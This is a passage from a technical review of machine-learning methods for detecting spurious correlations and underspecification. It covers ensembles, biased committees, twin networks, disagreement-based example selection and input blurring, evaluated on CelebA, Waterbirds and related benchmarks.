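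The detectors then had to separate 500 conflict images from 500 matching ones. One baseline was the maximum-probability score, which is 1 minus the network's highest predicted probability. The others were nearest-neighbour distances like those in the tabular experiments. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Score | Male, Eyeglasses | Male, Hat | Attractive, Eyeglasses | Attractive, Hat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
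| Local ensemble, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensemble, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |
| Maximum probability | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Nearest neighbour, pixels | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| Nearest neighbour, all activations | 0.584 | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.533 |
| Nearest neighbour, last hidden layer | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.480 | 0.497 |

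The better of the two local-ensemble variants beat the best baseline on the first and last tasks by a statistically significant but small margin of about 0.03, and practically matched it on the other two. But the better variant differed between tasks. The loss gradient was clearly better when the label was Male, and the prediction gradient was better when it was Attractive. A developer would have to choose between them without any conflict images to test them on. Averaged over the four tasks, the loss gradient scores 0.59 and maximum probability 0.58. The prediction gradient, which is the variant that measures sensitivity directly, averages 0.50, no better than chance.

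The loss-gradient results rise and fall with the maximum-probability results, because the loss gradient mixes sensitivity with confidence. For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss and the one these networks used, the two factors can be written out exactly. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of one class and $z$ its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradient of the loss is then $(p-y)\,\nabla_\theta z$, where the label $y$ is 0 or 1. Keeping the lower of the scores for the two labels gives

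$$\min_{y} \lVert U^\top \nabla_\theta \ell \rVert = \big(1 - \max(p, 1-p)\big)\, \lVert U^\top \nabla_\theta z \rVert.$$

The first factor is the maximum-probability score, and the second is the local-ensemble sensitivity of the log-odds. Including the second factor changed the AUROC by between −0.007 and +0.032 compared with maximum probability alone. So most of what the loss-gradient version detected here was low confidence, which is available directly from the network's output.

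Madras and colleagues tried to explain why their score's performance differed so much between tasks. On the two tasks where it beat the baselines significantly, removing more eigenvectors helped, and the largest negative eigenvalue was smaller relative to the largest positive one. Training may therefore have stopped closer to a true minimum on those tasks, and the method assumes that training reaches one. This explanation is plausible, but four networks are too few to establish it.

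The weak results are hard to interpret because the experiment did not include a retrained ensemble. The local approximation might have missed real disagreement between training runs, or there might have been little disagreement to find because every run would have learned to look for glasses.

### Retrained networks on conflict inputs

Other experiments on CelebA suggest what retraining would have shown. In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks to recognise blond hair, changing only the seed. Only 6% of the blond people in the dataset are men, so a network can do well by treating men as dark-haired, and blond men are the conflict inputs. A single network classified 9.4% of them correctly. Averaging all 20 networks' predictions raised this to 21.8%, which still left most of them misclassified. Averaging identical predictions would change nothing, so the networks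 must have differed on some of these photographs.

Ko and colleagues also measured disagreement directly on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes. Two ResNet-18 networks disagreed on 40% of images from the ten hardest classes and 8% of images from the ten easiest. Hard classes are not the same as conflict inputs, though. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) also describes cases in which averaging improved predictions for both groups but widened the gap between them. These cases are a reason to doubt that disagreement always concentrates on the group that a single network predicts worst.

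Runs may also disagree because they detect the correlate from different cues, rather than because some use the correlate and others use the true feature. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks that relied on a person's gender as a shortcut, and mapped which parts of each photograph influenced the prediction. One network focused mainly on the lips, while another with different starting weights focused on the hairstyle. Such networks might disagree about a photograph of a woman with short hair and lipstick. If her true label is the one that her gender suggests, the disagreement would be a false alarm, because the correlation still holds for her.

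### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually test methods for finding conflict examples in the training data on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a spurious correlate. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The training set contains 4,795 images:

| Group | Training images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
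| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A classifier that looks only at the background gets 95% of these images right. Unlike the experiment with glasses and hats, this training set has 240 exceptions, which a large network can memorise without learning what a waterbird looks like. In the test set, half the birds of each class appear on land and half on water, so the background no longer predicts the class. Some of the labels are wrong, but most studies use the original version to keep their results comparable.

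The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model handles worst. It measures how much the detected examples helped after retraining, which is only indirect evidence of how accurately the method found them. Results are hard to compare across papers. Ordinary training reaches 57% on Waterbirds in one of the studies below and 82% in another, which balanced the classes and trained on extra images with more exceptions. A method's result is therefore best compared with the same paper's results for ordinary training and for training with group labels, which record each image's class and correlate.

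### Biased committees

The committee methods build on an earlier two-network idea. *Learning from Failure* (2020) describes training one network to be as biased as possible by strengthening the predictions it makes early in training. A second network is then trained with more weight on the examples that are difficult for the biased one. The method works only as well as the biased network separates exceptions to the spurious correlation from examples that are difficult for other reasons.

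In 2022, Kim, Hwang and colleagues, in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, showed that this separation depends on arbitrary choices. They trained pairs of biased classifiers on CelebA hair colour from different starting weights, and the two classifiers in a pair gave different answers for some of the blond men. They therefore replaced the single biased classifier with a committee:

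1. Train a feature extractor on the images without using any labels, so that the class correlations have less influence on it, and freeze it.
2. Train 40 small classifiers on these features, each on its own random sample of 300 training images. Exceptions are rare, so most samples contain few of them and most classifiers learn the shortcut.
3. Count how many classifiers label each training image correctly, and train the main classifier with more weight on the images that most of them get wrong.
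4. As training proceeds, also train the committee to imitate the main classifier on images outside each member's own sample, so that the weights shift towards exceptions that the main classifier still gets wrong.

If a share $c$ of the committee labels an image correctly, its weight is $1/(c + 0.02)$. The table compares this weight with the vote disagreement that a detector without labels would measure:

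| Correct classifiers out of 40 | Weight | Vote disagreement (two classes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 |

An image that every classifier gets wrong receives the highest weight, even though the classifiers agree on it. Only the label distinguishes it from an image that every classifier gets right. A committee can therefore be good at finding exceptions in the training data and still miss the same kind of image at test time, when labels aren't available.

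On CelebA hair colour, ordinary training on the frozen features gave a worst-group accuracy of 38.5%. Giving more weight to the examples a single biased classifier got wrong raised it to 64.1%, using the committee instead raised it to 81.3%, and adding the imitation step raised it to 85.5%. A method that used group labels and a larger network reached 88.5%. The jump from 64.1% to 81.3% isn't entirely due to having more classifiers, because the single classifier used a cruder weighting rule. But when Kim and colleagues varied the committee's size, accuracy increased with size up to about 40 members.

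Lee and colleagues use a committee one step earlier, to make the biased network more biased. They train five networks briefly and remove a training image if at least three of them give its true label a low probability. The biased network then learns from the remaining images, most of which follow the correlation. Its mistakes are a more reliable sign of exceptions to the correlation, because it has had less chance to memorise those exceptions.

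A committee does not always outperform a single biased network. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) compares the two on medical images. When 99% of the training images followed the correlation, ordinary training classified only 4.9% of the conflict images in the test set correctly, compared with 64.4% for the single biased network of *Learning from Failure* and 81.2% for a committee. When 95% followed the correlation, the single biased network did better, with 86.4% against the committee's 73.6%. In the 99% case, the committee was also less accurate than ordinary training on images that followed the correlation, at 75.1% compared with 99.0%.

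### Twin networks

A network that has memorised the exceptions in its training set no longer gets them wrong, so its mistakes no longer help identify them. Stopping training early can prevent this, but without group labels it is hard to know when to stop. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, gives more weight to the examples that a briefly trained network misclassifies. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 76.2% over four benchmarks when it was tuned with group labels, and 58.9% when it was tuned without them.

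In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by training two networks, called twins, each on a different random half of the training data. Every example is then new to one twin, which cannot have memorised it.

During training, each twin also predicts the labels of the other half. If it confidently predicts the wrong label for an example, the method may replace the true label with that prediction, and the other twin then trains on it. With two classes, a wrong label predicted with probability $p$ replaces the true one with probability $2p - 1$, which is 0.8 for $p = 0.9$ and 0 for a pure guess ($p = 0.5$). The replaced labels mostly belong to exceptions, so both twins increasingly rely on the shortcut. After training, the method marks every example for which at least one twin fails to predict the original label. A standard robust training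 method then minimises the highest loss among the resulting groups.

On Waterbirds, robust training with the twins' groups raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% under ordinary training to 88.1%, while the same method with human group labels reached 86.5%. On CelebA hair colour, the twins' groups raised it from 54.3% to 89.1%, and human labels reached 88.3%. Over four image and text benchmarks, the average was 80.4% with the twins' groups and 80.5% with human labels. Finding the groups takes about as much compute as one ordinary training run.

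The twins resemble a small ensemble, but the method's signal is a shared mistake, as in a biased committee, rather than disagreement. Replacing labels pushes the two networks towards the same answers, and Pezeshki and colleagues found that they ended up agreeing closely. Detecting a shared mistake requires the label.

The method also assumes that the easier feature is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with coloured digits. In the training data, the digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time and its colour matched 85% of the time. In one version of the task, shape was the feature that stayed reliable at test time, and in the other it was colour. The unreliable feature matched the label on only 10% of test images. The pooled training data looked the same in both versions, but the results were opposite:

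| Reliable feature | Ordinary training | Twin networks | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |

As in the two-feature example, developers cannot tell from the training data which feature is right. A developer who uses the twins assumes that the right feature is the harder one to learn.

### Choosing examples by disagreement

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes a method that uses disagreement. It is based on the hypothesis that an ordinarily trained network already represents the true feature, but its last layer gives too much weight to the spurious one. If so, adjusting the last layer on a small, well-chosen set of examples should be enough to correct this.

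To choose the examples, the method runs two versions of the network on unseen images or texts. Depending on the variant, the second version is a copy saved earlier in training or the same network with dropout applied to its last layer. The method picks the examples on which the two versions' predicted probabilities differ most, has a person label them, and uses the labels to adjust the last layer. As few as 20 labels can be enough.

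The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent. CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not, and MultiNLI contains sentence pairs to classify by their logical relation.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, with balanced classes | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer, random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
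| Last layer, disagreement under dropout | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| Last layer, disagreement with earlier copy | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Last layer, group labels | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Choosing examples by disagreement with an earlier copy of the model gives results close to those with group labels, but choosing them at random also does well. Disagreement is better by an average of only 2.5 points, and it is worse on CivilComments. Some of the advantage could be chance, since each method was run three times and random choice had a standard deviation of 6.4 points on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the unseen images are already balanced between land and water within each class, which helps any method that trains on them.

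More directly, the high-disagreement examples contained a larger share of the worst-performing groups than the unseen data as a whole. LaBonte and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that disagreement is higher on minority examples regardless of which of the two versions relies more on the correlate. This matters because networks do not always improve on minority examples during training. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, contrary to the assumption behind Just Train Twice.

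This method selects examples before anyone has labelled them, so its score could also flag conflict inputs at test time, unlike the scores from committees and twins. Dropout is also an arbitrary choice in the sense used here. The earlier copy is less clearly one, because it may be a worse model, and disagreement with a worse model doesn't show that the training data left the answer open.

### Blurring the input

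Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, changes the image instead of the network. After training, Kumar blurs each Waterbirds training image and records whether the predicted class changes. The blur is about a tenth of the image wide, which removes fine detail but keeps coarse shapes and colours. Other methods, such as the one in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), look for exceptions early in training because networks tend to learn simple correlates first.

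The prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The method flagged 462 images, of which 169 (37%) were real exceptions, and it found 70% of all the exceptions. Kumar then retrained the network, sampling flagged and unflagged images of each class equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true groups.

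Kumar explains the result by memorisation. The network can use one shared rule for the images that follow the correlation but has to fit each exception individually, and such a fit breaks easily. A simpler explanation may be that the blur removes much of the bird's detail but leaves the background colour. If the network then relies on the background, its prediction will flip on exactly those images where the background matches the wrong class. If so, blurring would work much less well when the correlate is a fine detail, such as a small scanner mark, because the blur would erase it. Kumar's results can't distinguish between these explanations because they cover only one dataset, one seed and one size of blur.

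In either case, Kumar varies the input while keeping the weights fixed, which does not measure sensitivity to arbitrary training choices. Retraining and local ensembles measure that by varying the weights for a given input. In the two-feature example, the gradient of the prediction $w_1a + w_2b$ with respect to the input is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every input. A small disturbance of the features therefore moves the prediction by the same amount on (1, 1) and on the conflict input (1, −1), even though retraining can reverse the answer on (1, −1) and leaves the answer on (1, 1) unchanged.

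The result on training images also does not carry over to new ones. The network had learned the correct labels of most exceptions in the training set, so blurring could change its predictions for them. But it may label a new photograph of a waterbird on land "landbird" before any blurring. If the background drives that prediction, a blur that preserves the background will not change it, and the method will treat the error as a stable prediction.

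### Naming the correlate

These methods output groups of images rather than named features, so a person has to work out what the images in a group have in common. Pezeshki and colleagues applied their twin networks to CIFAR-10, which has no group labels. The aeroplanes that the networks classified correctly were mostly shown against blue skies, and the deer against green landscapes. The misclassified ones had less typical surroundings, so background colour is the likely correlate. Correlates are harder to identify when people don't notice them or have no word for them, and *ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes identifying specific correlates without group labels as an open challenge.

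Tools that explain individual predictions can also help identify shortcuts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps which regions of an image contribute to a shortcut in a trained network, and how this varies between images. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a system that looks for recurring sounds in explanations of an audio classifier's predictions. In tests with five planted correlations, classifiers learned a shortcut in four cases. The system clearly described the responsible sound in three of them. In the fourth, the sound was wind, but the system described it only as "a continuous sound". It did not report a shortcut for any classifier that hadn't learned one.

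## When every training run makes the same mistake

Retraining can miss an ambiguity because it reveals only the alternatives that training reaches. When both weights started at zero in the two-feature example, every run output 0 on the conflict input, which at least suggested uncertainty. With a small change to the example, every run gives the same confident answer, even though the data still don't determine which answer is right.

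### A linear example with unequal features

Suppose the same linear model, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, is trained on inputs $(t, 10t)$ with label $t$, so the second feature is ten times as large as the first. The loss is then proportional to $(w_1 + 10w_2 - 1)^2$. The weights (1, 0), which use only the first feature, fit perfectly, and so do the weights (0, 0.1), which use only the second. On the conflict input (1, −10), the first pair predicts 1 and the second predicts −1.

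The slope of the loss is ten times as steep in $w_2$ as in $w_1$, so each step of gradient descent changes $w_2$ ten times as much. Since $x_2$ is also ten times as large, its contribution to the prediction grows 100 times as fast. Starting from zero, training ends at

$$w = \left(\tfrac{1}{101}, \tfrac{10}{101}\right) \approx (0.0099,\ 0.099).$$

The second feature now supplies 99% of every training prediction, and the prediction on (1, −10) is $(1 - 100)/101$, or about −0.98.

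Random starting weights alter this result only along the flat direction, $(10, -1)/\sqrt{101}$, because gradient descent never moves the weights that way. If each starting weight has standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction on an input $(a, b)$ has standard deviation

$$\sigma\,\frac{|10a - b|}{\sqrt{101}}.$$

The fraction is the local-ensemble score with one steep direction removed. It is 0 for every input of the form $(t, 10t)$ and about 1.99 for $(1, -10)$.

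| Standard deviation of starting weights | Average prediction on (1, −10) | Spread between runs | Local-ensemble score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| 1 | −0.98 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

In the first row, no realistic number of runs would include a positive answer. In the second, about 31% of runs give one. The data and the set of perfect models are the same in both rows. Underspecification depends on how much the good solutions differ, while seed variance depends on how often training reaches each of them, so seed variance can be close to zero even when underspecification is large.

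Feature scaling also affects the prediction here more than the seed does. Dividing $x_2$ by 10 before training, a routine preprocessing step, turns the problem back into the original two-feature example. The average prediction on the conflict input moves from −0.98 to 0, a change about 49 times as large as the spread between seeds in the first row.

Larger starting weights would fix the problem in this example, because a linear model keeps whatever its starting weights contained along the flat direction. They may not help in deep networks, which change their internal features during training. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) traces the variance of linearised ensembles to two sources of noise, and notes that nonlinear training can erase the patterns found in the linearised case.

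### Simplicity bias

Deep networks often rely on whichever feature is simplest to use. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces in the best decision boundary that uses only that feature. A single threshold separates the two classes along a linear feature. Along a "7-slab" feature, the classes alternate in seven bands, so separating them takes six thresholds.

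They trained networks on data in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with the simple feature removed.

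The same happened with images made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph, where zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues also tried the remedy from the linear example, multiplying the starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10, but it made no difference. Neither did other optimisers, dropout or a penalty on large weights. When they started from a network that already used the complex features, it kept some reliance on them but also came to use the simple feature. An ordinary random seed is very unlikely to produce such a starting point.

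Their ensemble experiment shows that separate runs can make the same mistakes when one feature is simpler than the others. In one dataset, all the features were equally simple. Separate runs relied on different features, and averaging five or ten networks raised accuracy by roughly 15% or 20% over a single network's 75%. In the other dataset, the simple feature was too noisy to give more than 75% accuracy, while each complex feature was perfectly reliable. Every run relied on the noisy feature and misclassified the same inputs, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. This goes beyond underspecification, because the data contained a better rule that no run learned.

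A network's internal layers can contain information that its output doesn't reflect. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) compares networks trained on ordinary Waterbirds images with networks trained on the birds alone. Both kinds were about equally accurate on test images that showed only the bird, so the ordinary networks had learned what the birds look like despite relying on the background. This supports the hypothesis behind the last-layer method of LaBonte and colleagues. It also means that training runs whose outputs agree may still have learned an alternative.

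### When more data breaks a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference as a trade-off between two costs. One is the number of bits $L$ needed to describe a rule, which is paid once. The other is the average number of extra bits $D$ needed to correct the rule's prediction for each label, which is paid $N$ times for $N$ training examples. A learner that minimises $L + ND$ switches from the shortcut to the true rule when

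$$N > \frac{L_{\text{true}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{true}}}.$$

Suppose the true rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per label. The switch to the true rule then comes at 20,000 examples. If the shortcut works perfectly in training, the true rule saves nothing, and more data of the same kind will never cause a switch. The shortcut did work perfectly in Madras and colleagues' CelebA training sets, which may be why their networks relied so heavily on the glasses or hat.

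Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a set of watermarks. As the data grew, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. More data did not always help, because it can also make a complicated but unreliable cue, such as a long list of watermarks, worth learning.

A related condition describes the start of training. In a simple model analysed in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the network initially learns the spurious feature faster if and only if

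$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and true features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples that follow the correlation. With $\alpha = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird. The condition averages over starting weights, so it predicts what a typical run learns first and leaves open how much runs vary around that. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar priority for a standard nonlinear test problem.

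If these accounts are right, training runs should mostly agree when one feature has a clear advantage and disagree when two features are closely matched. Disagreement would then be a poor way to detect the strongest shortcuts, which do the most damage.

### Plain ensembles with planted shortcuts

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, shows this pattern in a small experiment. Hidayat placed digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds. The test images paired the same backgrounds with the wrong digits. With very few backgrounds per digit, nearly all predictions followed the background, and averaging networks did not help. With eight backgrounds per digit, averaging eight networks raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With 32 or more, a single network already exceeded 91%. But the gain from averaging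 depended on the loss function, and with cross-entropy it never exceeded 5.3 points.

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, measured disagreement directly. They sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and added a shortcut that matched the class in 50%, 95% or 100% of training images. The shortcut was either a colour over the whole image or a single coloured pixel. They then showed ensembles of three networks the digit 0, which belongs to none of the classes.

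With a strong colour shortcut, the networks confidently gave conflicting answers, and mutual information was close to its maximum for most of the images analysed. The pixel shortcut had a similar but weaker effect. But when the pixel matched the class in every training image, the networks began to agree again as training continued. Without a shortcut, disagreement varied widely and was rarely complete.

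So some shortcuts can make an ensemble more responsive to new classes, while others can make it less responsive. But Wimmer and colleagues' test used a new class, so it does not measure how well disagreement flags conflict inputs.

### How often runs share errors

Shared errors are common on ordinary images too. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained 13 variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, changing, for example, the seed, data order, optimiser, learning rate or architecture. All 13 were right on the same 48.2% of test images and wrong on the same 14.3%. Average accuracy was 69%, so nearly half of a typical network's errors were on images that every network got wrong. If all the images had been equally difficult and the networks' errors independent, there would almost certainly have been no image among the 50,000 that all 13 got wrong.

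Error consistency, which Huang and colleagues used to compare their altered transformers, was about 0.7 between these networks. At 69% accuracy, two networks with that score share roughly four-fifths of their errors. Meding and colleagues cite earlier work that found an error consistency of 0.48 to 0.67 on three out-of-distribution datasets, so the errors were still not independent under distribution shift.

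These figures overstate how often disagreement misses an error. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so two networks can both be wrong but give different labels, which a disagreement score would detect. With only two classes, networks that are both wrong must give the same label, so disagreement never reveals the error. This was the case for the chest X-rays that Lockfisch and colleagues' networks consistently misclassified. Most shared ImageNet errors may not be due to shortcuts either. People could tell 81% of the time which of two images the networks would always get wrong, so many of these images are probably just unusual or hard to recognise.

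Keeping only the most accurate runs may make the problem worse. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes how MIT researchers trained thousands of models in one setting and tested them in another. The model with the best average performance could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. The researchers used an algorithm to search for groups on which the ranking reversed, so these percentages show how large such groups can be rather than how large they usually are. For example, some chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. If a shortcut raises accuracy on familiar data, a Rashomon set chosen by that accuracy will contain more models that use the shortcut.

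### What the spread of an ensemble leaves out

Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error on an input into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - \hat f)^2] = \text{noise} + (f - \mathbb{E}\hat f)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f).$$

Here $f$ is the true average answer and $\hat f$ is the prediction of one training run. The middle term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over all possible runs. Disagreement measures only the last term, the variance. In the unequal-feature example, if the correct answer on (1, −10) is 1, the squared bias is about 3.92. With small starting weights, the variance is 0.0004, about one ten-thousandth of the error.

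Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* from this decomposition that standard measures of a model's uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. The spread between models' predictions cannot measure bias, because that requires the true answer. Most methods also miss part of the variance. For example, a deep ensemble varies the seed but not the dataset, so it misses the variation that a new dataset would cause.

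They illustrate the problem with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and changes slowly on the right. The data on the left have almost no noise, but the networks all smooth over the oscillations in the same way, so the ensemble's spread there is low even though its predictions are systematically wrong. The networks also estimate the noise level, and this estimate rises because it absorbs the error. A developer could notice the rise, but it would suggest noisy data rather than a poor fit. If the networks learned a shortcut that worked perfectly in training, there would be no training error to raise the noise estimate, so the developer would not get even this indirect warning.

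The spread across training runs depends on the distribution of starting weights as well as on how far the data determine the answer. In the unequal-feature example, the runs are exact samples from a Bayesian posterior whose prior is that distribution. Their spread is therefore a valid measure of uncertainty only for someone who believed before seeing the data that both weights were within a few hundredths of zero. The data provide no evidence for or against that belief along the flat direction.

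Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied a closer approximation to neural networks. Each of their models computes $D$ random features of the input and trains only the weights that combine them. When $D$ exceeds the number of training points $N$, they prove that the average of infinitely many such models equals a single infinitely wide model, $h_\infty$. The variance between models is therefore

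$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big].$$

The spread measures how much we would expect a prediction to change if the model became infinitely wide. This change depends on the model's size, and it can be small even if the data don't determine the prediction.

If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \frac{r^2(x)\,\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D - N - 1},$$

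where $r^2(x)$ is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions. The other factors are the same for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian process does. But the amount of disagreement depends on width. With six training points, going from 200 features to 2,000 makes the variance about ten times smaller, although the data have not changed. A disagreement threshold chosen for a small model could therefore miss nearly everything in a larger one.

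With more realistic features, even the ranking can differ. Dern and colleagues found large discrepancies between the two measures for ReLU features. Their theory is also limited to models that do not learn their features and that start training with all the combining weights at zero, and it describes what can go wrong in principle. Their experiments with neural networks mainly tested whether ensembles predict like larger single networks, and the ensembles approximately did.

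Averaging can also hide disagreement. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) considers several large ensembles, each treated as one model. If each ensemble averages the predictions of $K$ independent runs, the variance between ensembles is $1/K$ of the variance between runs, so it approaches zero as $K$ grows. For example, random forests with more trees disagree less with each other. The paper suggests that a large network may behave like an ensemble internally. If so, separately trained large networks could agree because each has already averaged over conflicting rules.

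### Varying more than the seed

If changing the seed produces too few alternatives, developers can vary other choices. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 ImageNet models, mostly with accuracies between 74% and 78% to avoid confusing diversity with quality. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with other models and counted the images that only one of the two classified correctly. This count was lowest when only the starting weights differed, and rose with changes to training settings, then architecture, then training objective. It was highest when the second model had learned from a different large dataset.

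Averaging the outputs of ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) and ALIGN (75.5%), a model trained on a different dataset of images and text, gave 83.4% accuracy. The two models were also good at different things, as were ResNet-50 and CLIP, another model trained on images and text. CLIP did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature photographs. Two ResNet-50 networks with different starting weights did not specialise in this way.

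Changing the architecture alone seems less useful. In Meding and colleagues' experiment, it produced about as little variety as a graphics processor's random rounding differences. In their second comparison, practically all of 11 very different models, including CLIP, failed on the same 11.5% of images. However, when they removed the images that were always easy or always impossible, error consistency between many pairs of models fell close to zero. Model differences therefore matter on the remaining images, the only ones where disagreement about the correct label could help.

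Some architectural changes can redirect a network's preference for simple features. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), researchers optimised activation functions, the nonlinear operations inside a network, to favour either the digit or the photograph in images made by joining the two. Shah and colleagues had found that switching between standard activation functions had no effect, so the change probably has to be deliberate. Even with the optimised functions, networks that trained for long enough came to rely mainly on the simpler features.

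New data helps most if it comes from a different source. Jiang and colleagues' networks disagreed only slightly more when each had its own sample of CIFAR-10 images, and any spurious correlation in the source will appear in every sample from it. A dataset collected in another way may not contain the same correlation. But models trained on different datasets may disagree because one dataset contains information that the other lacks. Their disagreement can still be a useful warning of error, but it no longer shows that one particular dataset failed to determine the answer.

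Language models that share their pretraining tend to share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two copies of an answer-grading model that differed only in training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) calls plain ensembles a surprisingly strong baseline. It reports that ensembles of smaller models do better on OOD data than single larger models, contrary to what Dern and colleagues' theory would suggest. Explicitly training the members to differ improved on plain ensembles for larger image classifiers, but did not appear to help language models.

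## Training models to disagree on unlabelled inputs

Retraining with new seeds reveals an alternative answer only if training happens to reach it. A developer can instead search for one by training a second model to fit the same training data while disagreeing with the original model on some unlabelled inputs. If the second model can do both, the training data did not determine the answers on those inputs.

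In the example with unequal features, every run with small starting weights predicted about −0.98 on the conflict input (1, −10). Suppose we train a second model to fit the training data and also predict 1 on that input. The weights (1, 0) do both exactly, so one extra training run finds an alternative that no realistic number of seeds would have produced. Training the second model to predict −1 on the familiar input (1, 10) instead would fail, because every model that fits the data predicts 1 there.

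ERD, Detectron, DivDis and D-BAT, the best-known algorithms of this kind, date from 2022 or earlier. Researchers have since replaced parts of these algorithms and found conditions under which they fail.

### Too little pressure and too much

In the original two-feature example, suppose there are $n$ training examples and $m$ unlabelled inputs, all of which happen to be the familiar input (1, 1). The second model is trained to predict −1 on each of them, with weight $\lambda$. Writing $s = w_1 + w_2$, the total loss is

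$$n(s-1)^2 + \lambda m(s+1)^2,$$

which is lowest at

$$s = \frac{n - \lambda m}{n + \lambda m}.$$

The prediction on (1, 1) is $s$. With 100 training examples and 10 unlabelled inputs, it is 0.98 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 0 for $\lambda = 10$ and −0.67 for $\lambda = 50$. A large $\lambda$ therefore produces disagreement even on an input whose answer the training data determine, which would be a false alarm. On the conflict input (1, −1), any positive $\lambda$ is enough to produce disagreement, because the second model can change its answer without fitting the training data any worse. With $\lambda = 0$, training the second model is the same as retraining the first with a different random seed.

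A small weight on disagreement is not enough of a safeguard for neural networks, because they can memorise individual unlabelled inputs. With enough training, a network can fit the training data and still give a different answer on almost any image. Developers therefore also limit the training time. They monitor accuracy on held-out labelled data, which falls once training to disagree starts to cause errors on familiar inputs.

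### Regularised disagreement for new classes

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, use early stopping to find inputs from new classes. Their example is a hospital that collects unlabelled X-rays during the week and checks them for a new disease at the weekend. Their method, ERD, works as follows:

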